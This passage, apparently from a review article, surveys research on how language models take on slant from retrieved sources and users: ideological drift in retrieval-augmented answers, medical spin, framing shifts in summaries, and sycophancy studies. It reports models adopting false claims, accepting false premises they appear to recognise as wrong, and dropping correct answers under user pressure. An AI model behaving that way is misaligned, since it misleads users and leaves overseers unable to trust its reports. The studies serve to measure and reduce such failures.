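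The researchers used three dimensions, which gave them six discourses, and took the five most typical articles for each. Four older models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered questions with and without excerpts from these articles. To score the answers, the researchers joined all those for one discourse into a single text and turned it into a vector. They did the same with the reference articles and calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

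a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. One version of the score used a neural network that represents meaning, and another used word frequencies. These are the average scores for meaning:

| Discourse | Without excerpts | With excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of disputed treatments | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Mental health in the pandemic | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Research ethics | 0.78 | 0.78 |
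| Comparisons that favour disputed drugs | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Statistics that make disputed drugs look effective | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Sharing and discussion of data | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Answers usually became more similar to the articles after the models read excerpts from them. But the largest increase was for articles on mental health, so much of the effect may come from shared subject matter and vocabulary rather than ideology. An answer that accurately reported "these articles claim that hydroxychloroquine reduces deaths" would also score high on similarity. The prompt with the excerpts also included an instruction to use nothing else, so some of the increase comes from the models following that instruction.

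A second, "enhanced" prompt named the discourse, described it, listed its typical vocabulary and instructed the model to reflect this in its answer. This condition can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the prompt itself includes an instruction to slant the answer. In one published example, Gemini received no excerpts with either prompt. It rejected hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin as a COVID-19 treatment under the ordinary prompt but called the combination promising under the enhanced one.

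The similarity score does not reflect that reversal. Without excerpts, Gemini's answers on disputed treatments scored 0.81 for meaning with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the enhanced one. Each score pools several answers. The score fell even though at least one answer had switched to the position that the prompt described.

When the models had excerpts, the enhanced prompt raised the average score over the six discourses only from about 0.83 to 0.84 for meaning and from 0.80 to 0.82 for vocabulary. The paper reports that retrieval had a larger effect with this prompt, but for meaning, most of the difference comes from lower scores without excerpts.

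### Sampling temperature

Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, repeated the test at different sampling temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely token. If token i has the score sᵢ, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

exp(sᵢ / T)

If two tokens have scores that differ by 1, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to pick the higher-scoring one at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 3 times as likely at 0.9.

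At all five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, answers written with excerpts were more similar to the reference articles than answers written without excerpts. Similarity was lowest at 0.1. It peaked at 0.5 with the enhanced prompt but kept rising to 0.9 with the ordinary prompt, although according to the abstract, moderate temperatures gave the highest similarity.

Temperature had little effect on the scores. For Qwen2.5, the model with the highest scores, similarity in meaning stayed between 0.85 and 0.864 at every temperature. The choice of prompt had a much larger effect on all measures. Lowering the temperature to make a system more predictable is therefore unlikely to remove much slant.

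The researchers also showed GPT-4o mini a description of a discourse and told it to stay strictly neutral. This consistently lowered similarity, but more in vocabulary than in meaning, so the model may have paraphrased the articles while keeping many of their ideas. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not be enough to identify ideology and that human evaluation may be needed.

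### Spin in medical abstracts

In medical research, "spin" means reporting a trial in a way that overstates the treatment's benefits. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that, among sampled trials whose main result was not statistically significant, about 60% of abstracts contained spin. A system that retrieves abstracts will therefore often retrieve ones that overstate a treatment's benefits.

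The researchers used 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier study of human experts. Each pair described the same cancer trial, which had found no significant benefit on its main measure. One abstract contained spin, and the other was a neutral version of similar length. In one pair, the abstract with spin described a breast cancer treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator, while the neutral one called it "not more effective". Both gave the same result for the main measure. The neutral abstract also reported deaths and another outcome that showed no significant difference, so the two differed in which results they reported as well as in wording.

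Twenty-two models from 2023 and 2024 rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Both abstracts described the same trial, so the ratings should have been close. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin, compared with 0.71 points higher for the experts in the earlier study. Every model showed a larger gap than the experts.

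Models that could recognise spin were still influenced by it. When Yun and colleagues asked models whether an abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 97% of cases and the average model in 67%. But even the models that were right more than 80% of the time inflated their ratings more than the experts had.

The models did better when they used this ability first. Asking them to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment cut the average gap from 3.38 to 1.14. Supplying the correct label reduced it only to 1.94, and supplying the model's own earlier label reduced it to 2.59. In one example, GPT-4o mini's rating fell from 7 to 4 for an abstract with spin and from 3 to 2 for the neutral version.

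The researchers repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from other medical fields, with neutral versions written by GPT-4o. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99, perhaps because GPT-4o did not remove all the spin. Supplying the correct label reduced the gap to 1.05, but the models' own labels made no difference. Asking for a judgment and a rating together helped less than it had with the cancer abstracts.

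The models also reproduced spin in summaries written for a ten- or eleven-year-old's reading level. Three models rated the treatments from these summaries alone. When the original abstract contained spin, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings were 2.47 points higher, GPT-4o mini's were 3.59 points higher and OpenBioLLM's were 4.32 points higher. The gap depended more on which model rated the treatments than on which model wrote the summary.

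These ratings show that a difference between the two abstracts remained after the rewriting, but not how much it would mislead patients. The three judges had overreacted to spin in the original abstracts, and people might react less to the summaries than the judges did, as the experts had with the originals. Yun and colleagues did not ask lay readers and could not tell whether the models had amplified the spin or only passed it on.

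### How often summaries change the framing

Framing is the choice of what to emphasise and how to describe it. Strong framing is common in ordinary sources. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted 63,926 Chinese news headlines into five levels of framing strength. The top two levels covered suspense, threats and combinations of devices. They made up 25.2% of health headlines but 7.3% of finance headlines, and their share varied by outlet from 6.8% at Xinhua to 17.2% at Jingchu Net.

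Models can also add their own framing. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared summaries by 27 models with human-written summaries of the same news articles. Framing was often more common in the models' summaries, and rates were especially high for science and public health.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a summary changes its source's sentiment. The sources were 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the pairs with different labels.

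| Model | Reviews with changed sentiment | Interviews with changed sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 21.9%. The study's published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), gives 26.4% over all the models it tested.

Summaries rarely changed the sentiment of a text from positive to negative or the other way round. In summaries of reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. In summaries of interviews, changes towards neutral were only slightly more common than changes away from it. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, 13.1% of summaries made a positive or negative interview neutral, while 11.5% made a neutral interview positive or negative.

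Errors in labelling can look like changes in framing. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10% of texts, with errors independent across texts and split equally between the two wrong labels. Even if every summary had the same sentiment as its source, about 18.5% of the pairs would have different labels. The measured rates are therefore hard to interpret without an estimate of the classifier's error rate.

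A test with readers gives better evidence that summaries can change decisions. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI-generated summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 52% of cases after reading the originals and in 84% after reading the summaries. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%, although the published abstract describes readers as "32% more likely" to buy.

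The researchers chose reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions for this test, so the effect may be smaller for ordinary reviews. The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that the models tended to tone down positive reviews. A summary with less enthusiastic wording may still make a product more attractive by leaving out minor complaints, but a single sentiment label would not detect that.

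### When equal balance is wrong

The fixed mix of two supporting and two opposing documents can mislead readers when the evidence strongly favours one side, because both sides get the same number of documents regardless of how well the evidence supports them.

The COVID-19 collection is an example, although nobody tested the fixed mix on it. According to the follow-up paper, 116 of the collection's 1,107 articles promoted disputed treatments. Five articles drawn at random would include about 0.5 of these on average, whereas a fixed mix could include two. The difference matters most for questions that rigorous trials have answered, such as whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The proportion of articles is also an unreliable guide to the evidence, since many articles may repeat one weak trial and many of the others deal with different questions.

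Yang and colleagues left out questions with an accepted answer, so their experiment can't show what would happen on those. They started with almost equal numbers of documents for and against, so the system's mean stance was already close to zero before they added anything. On questions where the evidence favours one side, the right mean might be +0.5. Moving it to zero would then count as an improvement by their measure but make the answers worse.

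Their added instruction better allows for one side having stronger evidence, because it asks for a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested". A model could read two documents from each side and still conclude that one side is right. But the model would have to judge the evidence well, and Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models gave little weight to scientific references. The instruction was also less effective than the other part of the remedy when each was used alone.

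In the COVID-19 follow-up, the model was instructed to stay strictly neutral and avoid reflecting whichever discourse it was shown, including the one on research ethics. Any movement away from the articles lowered the similarity score and counted as success. A model could therefore earn a low score by rejecting an unsupported claim or by becoming vague about a well-supported one.

Alessa and colleagues' most effective remedy for framing changes in review summaries was to make negative words less likely while the model wrote. For Llama-3-8B, this lowered the rate of such changes only from 14.5% to 13.6%. It also pushes every summary away from negative wording, which is wrong when a review is negative for good reason.

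The remedy for medical spin deals with unequal evidence more directly. It instructs the model to compare an abstract's claims with its results, so the model can report that a treatment did not work without having to add something favourable. But this depends on evidence of the problem in the text, such as figures in an abstract that contradict its claim that a treatment is effective. A true article that gives only one side's arguments may contain no sign of what it leaves out.

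A system could use both methods by searching for each side's best evidence and then asking the model to weigh it. It would still have to decide whether a question is open before guaranteeing each side a place among the sources. A system that treated the effectiveness of hydroxychloroquine as open would look for articles defending a discredited treatment, and it would leave a one-sided search uncorrected if it treated a real policy dispute as settled.

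## Experiments on sycophancy to context

When a model adopts a false claim from its prompt, it may be trying to please the person who made the claim, or it may be giving too much weight to its input. These explanations predict different behaviour. A model that seeks approval should defer to its user more than to a textbook, and less when the user can't see the answer. A model that overweights its input should defer to any source, especially one that looks reliable. The difference matters for grounding because approval-seeking wouldn't explain why a model adopts false claims from retrieved pages.

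### One claim from many speakers

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering many subjects, and kept those that the models answered correctly. They then added one sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible. The versions differed only in the source of this wrong answer. In one, the user wrote "I believe the answer is" and named the option. In others, a friend, a professor, a textbook or two independent experts gave it, or a lookup tool that the model called returned it.

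The models followed false claims from every kind of speaker, but they followed apparently credible sources far more often than they followed the user. They followed the lookup tool especially often. Most models followed an answer nearly as often when the user merely reported that a tool had returned it, so the apparent value of a lookup influenced them more than whether the result came from the tool or the user. The user had more influence than an unnamed third party with an equally unsupported opinion, which gives the approval account some support.

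In another version, the prompt described an independent source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models followed its wrong answer more often as the stated figure rose. Some of this deference was reasonable. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the endorsed option 0.1, and the question has ten options. If the source is right 90% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong options, Bayes' rule raises the endorsed option to

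(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1/9) = 0.9

and the model should switch, even though the new answer happens to be false. With a source that is right 20% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.2, and the model should keep its answer.

The researchers also tested prompts in which the user and a source disagreed. A prompt might say that a university professor favours one wrong option and that the user believes another. When the models abandoned their correct answer, they chose the more trustworthy source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a wide margin. A model that mainly tended to agree with its user would do the opposite. However, the user is the one who mentions the professor, so choosing the professor's option may not seem like much of a slight to the user.

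### Hiding the answer from the user

If a model agrees with a user only to please them, it should stop when the user won't see the answer. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

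To check whether the models had ignored the description of the audience, the researchers asked them who would receive the response and gave them a second decision in the same prompt. For example, writing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while "SAFE" earned 0.4 points either way. The better choice depended on the audience, so the task could show whether the models used that information when it affected their score.

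The experiment is weaker evidence against approval-seeking than it may seem. In both conditions, the instructions told the model that only factual correctness affected its score, so it had no reason in either to seek the user's approval. Training may also have made the model agree out of habit, regardless of who reads the answer. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which both people and the preference models used in training gave higher ratings to responses that affirmed the user. The experiment is evidence against the model trying to please its current reader, but it doesn't show whether a reward for pleasing people created the habit.

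### Fewer errors accepted, fewer corrections accepted

To see whether models that resist users also resist good information, the researchers added questions that a model had first answered incorrectly and had the speaker endorse the correct option. These made up half of the new set. The figures below therefore combine false claims with useful corrections:

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
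|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 resisted users, but it also rejected most answers from credible sources, including corrections it should have accepted. It distinguished users from credible sources by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, so its resistance to users doesn't show better judgment about whom to trust. Testing the models only with users would make Opus 5 seem much better than Sonnet 5.

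A model that is more confident in its first answer will be less likely to change it, whether the user or a source disagrees, which could explain the difference between the two. To address this, the researchers varied the instructions given to the same model. They tried two system prompts against sycophancy, both of which mentioned only the user, and also adjusted the internal activations of two small open models. These changes made the models adopt both the user's and the source's answers less often. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. The accuracy formula predicts this trade-off between resisting falsehoods and accepting corrections when a model simply relies less on its input.

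### Removing a thousand weights

The two kinds of deference might rise and fall together without having a common cause inside the network. Shapira and colleagues looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by deleting the weights that most supported sycophantic answers. For each weight w, they estimated the effect of setting it to zero as

−w · ∂ℓ/∂w

where ℓ is the negative log-probability of an answer in which the model gave in to the user. A large positive value predicts that the sycophantic answer will become less likely without the weight. They averaged this over 512 examples, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero. That is about one in ten million.

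On new questions with the same kinds of prompt, the share of answers that changed under the user's influence fell from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. It also fell when the user pushed back after the answer, in wording that the 512 examples had not used. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Scores on general tests mostly stayed within 4 points of the originals.

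Deleting the weights also weakened the influence of claims from outside sources, although none of the examples used to choose the weights contained such a claim. The next table gives the average shift in log-odds towards the asserted answer. An increase of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7.

| Who asserted what | Llama: before → after | Qwen: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
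| User, correct answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| Reliable source, correct answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the remedy reduced the influence of users' wrong answers by 35%, as intended, but it also reduced the influence of correct answers from reliable sources, which it should have preserved, by 53%. The results were better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42% and 25%, so the two effects can be at least partly separated.

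The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. It selected 39% of the same weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original search with fresh examples recovered 85% and 70% of the weights, while a search based on plain factual recall recovered about 1%. The two kinds of deference therefore share some weights, but most of the selected weights differ. The researchers could run this test only on the small models because it requires access to the weights, so the overlap in frontier models is unknown.

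Prompting a model against sycophancy can harm its general performance more than deletion does. Telling Llama to avoid being overly agreeable cut the share of changed answers to 21.8%, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. In Qwen, the same prompt reduced the share of changed answers only from 51.3% to 48.3% and still lowered the MMLU score by 10 points.

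### From one-line claims to long documents

These experiments cite a textbook in one sentence, "A standard textbook for this subject gives the answer as B", without providing any of its text. A real source gives reasons, dates and figures that a model can compare with one another and with what it learned in training. It may also mention the disputed claim only once in 20 pages, whereas the sentence in these experiments names the option that the model must choose or reject. A model could easily give too much weight to the sentence and very little to the same claim in a long report, or it could change its answer because of detail that a single sentence lacks.

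The models also had to return only an option letter, so they couldn't write that the textbook gives B but is probably mistaken. In ordinary use, that would be an excellent grounded answer.

One result from the small models suggests that the appearance of an argument matters. Llama changed 89.7% of its answers when the user claimed to have a reason, for example that the wording of the question ruled out the other choices, but gave no reasoning that the model could check. Documents contain many such claims, but the experiment can't show how much they add to the influence of a full page.

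### False premises inside a task

Users often include a false claim in a request without asking whether it is true. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, collected 300 such requests. One asks for the features of Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch, but the car launched in 2012. They sent each request to eight models, first by itself and then with details of the user's task added. For example, the user might be writing a literature review and want formal prose in LaTeX that covers only what they had outlined. Correction suppression occurs when a model corrects the false claim in the plain request but accepts it when the task details are added.

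| Model | Corrected in the plain request | Also held up in every task version | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
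| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

The suppression rate is the share of premises corrected in the plain request that the model later accepted. The paper's text gives a range of 19% to 90%. The researchers tested each premise in up to ten task versions and counted it as suppressed if the model fully accepted it in any of them, so these are not rates per request. For example, a model that accepted a premise 20% of the time, independently in each version, would accept it at least once in ten versions with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. In a separate comparison that combined all the task details, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4.0%.

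Some of this acceptance comes from following instructions. The task prompts discouraged unrequested comment, which includes pointing out errors. With a 50-word limit and no such instruction, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 10.3% of the premises. This rose to 61.0% when the prompt also said there was no need to verify the basics, and to 90.0% when it required a statement of fact without caveats, which amounts to asking the model not to correct the premise.

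Obedience does not fully explain the results, though. A model could have written 2012 without comment, which Chen and colleagues would have counted as a correction. Such silent corrections are impossible for a premise like the invented merger of OpenAI and Anthropic. Harmless requirements also raised full acceptance. Across six models, adding only a length limit raised it by 8.9 points on average, and adding only a style instruction raised it by 6.1, compared with 10.1 for a mild instruction against extras.

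Qwen3.5-9B gave in most often when the falsehood was an invented product version, accepting 26 of 38 after correcting them in the plain request. A model can't know which products have appeared since its training, so accepting the user's word is more defensible for a product version than for the date of a past event.

### Whether the model still registers the error

Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B's internals to test whether the task had made it overlook the falsehoods. They used 134 false premises that the model had corrected in the plain request but accepted in the task. Its representations of the false claim were nearly identical in both settings (cosine similarity above 0.99). The surprisal of the claim's words, calculated from the probabilities the model gave them, also followed the same pattern in both (correlation of 0.96).

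The results were different at the final token before the answer. Its representations in the two conditions overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle ones, where the model may have been selecting different kinds of response. In the task condition, this token's attention to the false claim was about 0.6 times as high as in the other condition in the early layers, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in the late ones. The researchers conclude that the model detects the error but selects a response that doesn't correct it.

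The evidence suggests knowledge of the error but doesn't rule out other explanations. Both prompts contain the same false words, so similar representations are unsurprising. A model may also assign a low probability to an unusual name or number whether or not the claim is true. A comparison with true premises of the same form would help separate knowledge of the error from these effects.

The researchers used the difference between conditions as a remedy. They averaged the change in the final token's internal state from task to plain request, which gave a direction d, and added it while the model wrote:

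h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original state in one middle layer and α sets the strength. On the 134 premises, Qwen's correction rate rose from 0% to 58.2%, but its accuracy on a sample of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 77.6% to 61.0%. A second method strengthened the influence on the answer of words that received much more attention in late layers than in early ones. The correction rate with this method was 32.8%, without the loss in accuracy. With an instruction to check facts, the rate was 20.5%. All three correction rates were measured on false premises, so they can't show whether the remedies also make a model dispute true ones.

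### When the user disputes the evidence

A user may reject a good source that a grounded system relies on. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict using two US National Climate Assessments, government reports that rate confidence in each main finding from low to very high. The researchers asked 19 open models, with at most 32 billion parameters each, to give the confidence ratings of 770 claims. They first supplied the claim alone, then added the report's description of the evidence, its discussion of research gaps and finally its explanation of the rating.

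Users applied pressure by stating a wrong rating as their own view, by questioning the model's rating or by appealing to unnamed researchers. These are the shares of correct ratings under the appeal to researchers:

| Model | Claim alone | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus explanation of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
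| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Without pressure, Mistral got 52.9% right from the claim alone. Evidence restored much of its accuracy but made Llama and Gemma more likely to give in, especially when the evidence included the research gaps. An honest account of what scientists don't know may have lent support to the user's doubts. All four models did much better with the explanation of the rating, but that text often contains the rating itself, and about half of their answers were still wrong.

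The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, appeared immune to the appeal to researchers, with 54.2% correct both with and without it. But 53.9% of the claims were rated "high", so a model that always answered "high" would do about as well. The appeal may have had no effect because the model's answers hardly depended on the prompt at all.

Each prompt also followed the disagreement with an order to "rate it accordingly", so a model that complied may have followed the instruction without accepting the user's view of the evidence. Shapira and colleagues' prompts stated an opinion and left the choice to the model, so they measure deference more cleanly.

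Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, tested how language models respond to pressure when answering financial questions. The researchers work for Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. The models had to find figures in company documents and calculate with them. After a model answered, the user either said the answer was wrong or said so and proposed a different one. In a third condition, the prompt included personal beliefs and preferences that the researchers had written to favour a wrong answer.

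| Model and test | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User proposes another | Personal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, FinanceBench | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, FinanceBench | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, Finance Agent | 67% | 67% | 69% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Finance Agent | 65% | 63% | 44% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, Finance Agent | 50% | 38% | 22% | 12% |

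Zhao and colleagues describe the effects of open disagreement as low to modest, which is true of GPT-5.2 but not of every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 62% to 36% on Finance Agent when the user proposed another answer. Personal preferences usually did more harm, and the models' responses often did not mention that the preferences had influenced the answer.

A system that remembers its users can retrieve such preferences along with its documents. When the researchers supplied the preferences through a memory tool, most models did better than when the preferences were in the prompt, though usually worse than without them. A tool had unusual influence in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, but it was presented as returning the answer to the question. The memory tool returned information about the user, which is not evidence about a company's accounts.

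When a second model removed biased preferences before GPT-5.2 answered, GPT-5.2's accuracy on FinanceBench rose from 49% to 67%, still well below the original 87%. The second model had trouble recognising preferences written in technical financial language.

### After the user takes it back

If a model defers to please its user, it should drop a false claim when the user does. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer over several turns and then withdraw the pressure. Seven open models answered 500 questions from each of two tests, for 14 combinations of model and test. The main measure was

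p(wrong answer after the reset) − p(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

which is zero if the earlier pressure has left no trace. After an ordinary request to ignore the earlier messages, the difference was 0.659 for Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro and 0.272 for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B showed only a small difference.

An explicit retraction by the user, a stronger system instruction and a request to verify the answer each restored clean behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations. The standard was strict, so other combinations may have improved without passing. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11 combinations, and rebuilding only the facts of the task worked in 12. Deleting the pressure worked in all 14, as expected, since the result is very close to the clean conversation.

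When Shnaidman kept the false history but added trusted evidence, average accuracy also rose, from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the share of answers that matched the user's false claim fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. Shnaidman built this evidence from the tests' own correct answers, so the result is an upper limit for a real search, which might return nothing useful or another page with the same falsehood.

These results favour overweighting as an explanation, because a user who has retracted a claim no longer wants agreement with it. Shnaidman's controls also show that merely mentioning the wrong answer does not explain the whole effect, so simple word copying, as in contextual entrainment, is unlikely to be the full cause. However, the model may also be staying consistent with its own earlier concessions, since the conversation in the published example contains its agreement with the user as well as the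 user's claim.

### Questions that find their own evidence

A user's belief can also slant the answer before the model reads any documents, because the search starts from the user's words. Suppose someone asks, "Why do repairs to Millbrook Pool cost £900,000?" when that figure is false. A page that repeats the figure will match the question better than one that doesn't.

In a simplified retriever, each vector has only three numbers: how strongly the text concerns the pool repairs, how strongly it features £900,000 and how strongly it features £400,000. A neutral question about the cost is (1, 0, 0), and the leading question is (1, 0.5, 0). The inner products rank three invented pages as follows:

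| Page | Vector | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furious post with the false figure | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Council accounts with the true figure | (0.9, 0, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Correction that mentions both figures | (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The council accounts rank first for the neutral question and last for the leading one. The leading question also raises the rank of the correction, because a page that refutes a claim has to repeat it. A leading question is therefore most dangerous when no one has published a correction, as with many local or recent claims.

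When a search is worded to match a claim, finding a page that agrees is weak evidence for the claim. Suppose such a search finds at least one agreeing page for 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.19, which raises a prior probability of 0.1 to only about 0.12. A model that treats the page as an independent source that is right 90% of the time would raise it to 0.5.

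After a leading question, the search also returns the user's opinion in the form most likely to sway a model, as a result with a publisher's name on it. The models that Shapira and colleagues tested resisted an unsupported belief better than a reference or a tool result. A model may therefore agree with the user even if it has no tendency to please them, and an instruction to be less agreeable would not change the search.

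A model that writes its own queries could prevent this by searching for "Millbrook Pool repair cost" without the figure, or by running a second search for evidence against the figure. But if the model copies the premise into its query, the rewritten search will have the same slant, and the user won't see why.

### Approval-seeking or over-updating

Credible sources, such as textbooks and tools, moved models more than users did. This is the strongest evidence that models overweight what they read, because a wish to please can't explain deference to a textbook or a tool. The lasting effect of retracted claims and the partly shared weights also support this explanation. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat factual sycophancy as one failure of in-context updating, in which the model relies too much on what the user says.

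Some of their own results fit approval-seeking better than overestimation of evidence. In one test of the two small models, the user stated no belief, only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. A wish isn't evidence, so a model that only overestimates evidence shouldn't change its answer. Llama still changed 57.7% of its answers and Qwen 73.6%, which was more than Qwen had changed when the user stated a belief. The models may have read some of these wishes as requests, but complying with a request for a false answer is closer to pleasing the user than to weighing evidence. Deleting the 1,000 weights reduced these changes too, to 38.7% for Llama and 36.0% for Qwen, so the weights affect more than how the models handle evidence.

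Correction suppression poses a different problem for the updating account. If Chen and colleagues are right that the model still registers the error, it has written what the task seemed to require without updating on the fact. In their main tests, Shapira and colleagues observe only the answers, and they acknowledge that these can't establish what a model "thinks". A model that adopts a textbook's answer might have updated on the textbook's claim, or it might have learned that the textbook's answer is usually the expected one when a prompt mentions a textbook.

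A single sycophancy score hides which kind of pressure a model gives in to. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models on moral dilemmas, with a user either stating the opposite opinion or challenging the answer without offering one. Across ten of the models, rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often after a fairly confident opinion than with no pressure, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points after the opinion and 21.7 after the challenge. These results are evidence against a single general tendency to seek approval, which should have made the models that gave in to opinions also give in to challenges.

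Insults moved the models less than polite challenges did, which also casts doubt on the idea that they are avoiding displeasure. The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, though, so these figures measure changed answers, not errors. A count of changed answers would not distinguish corrections from new mistakes. In a separate set of arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

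"Sycophancy" also covers flattering a user's work and approving of a user's conduct. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent reduction in either after deleting the weights. Llama became slightly less positive about users' poems (46.4% to 42.9%) but more positive about their mathematics (47.3% to 56.8%). These behaviors may have a different cause from sycophancy to context, since overweighting evidence doesn't readily explain why a model praises a bad poem, and a desire to please doesn't readily explain why it believes a web page the user has never seen.

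## Audits and incidents in deployed systems

The experiments described so far used passages that researchers had chosen or altered. A commercial assistant answers from whatever its own search returns, and the company can change the search, the model and the instructions at any time. Auditors question these products and check the answers, usually without seeing the retrieved text. An assistant can misreport a good source, repeat a bad one or add its own slant, and most published error rates combine at least two of these failures.

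### News answers in 18 countries

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is one of the largest audits of AI answers to news questions. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written each one. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

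The next table gives the share of answers with significant problems. The last four rows come from dividing the study's published counts.

| Significant problem | ChatGPT | Copilot | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 36% | 37% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Facts, not counting quotations | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 10% | 13% | 14% |
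| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Editorialising credited to the broadcaster | 4% | 3% | 7% | 11% | 6% |

Gemini came last overall because of its sourcing, although it had the fewest significant factual errors. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims such as "according to Radio France" that readers could not verify. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini named the broadcaster because it was asked for the broadcaster's sources, so people who don't ask for them may see fewer of these claims. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems falls from 31% to 18%.

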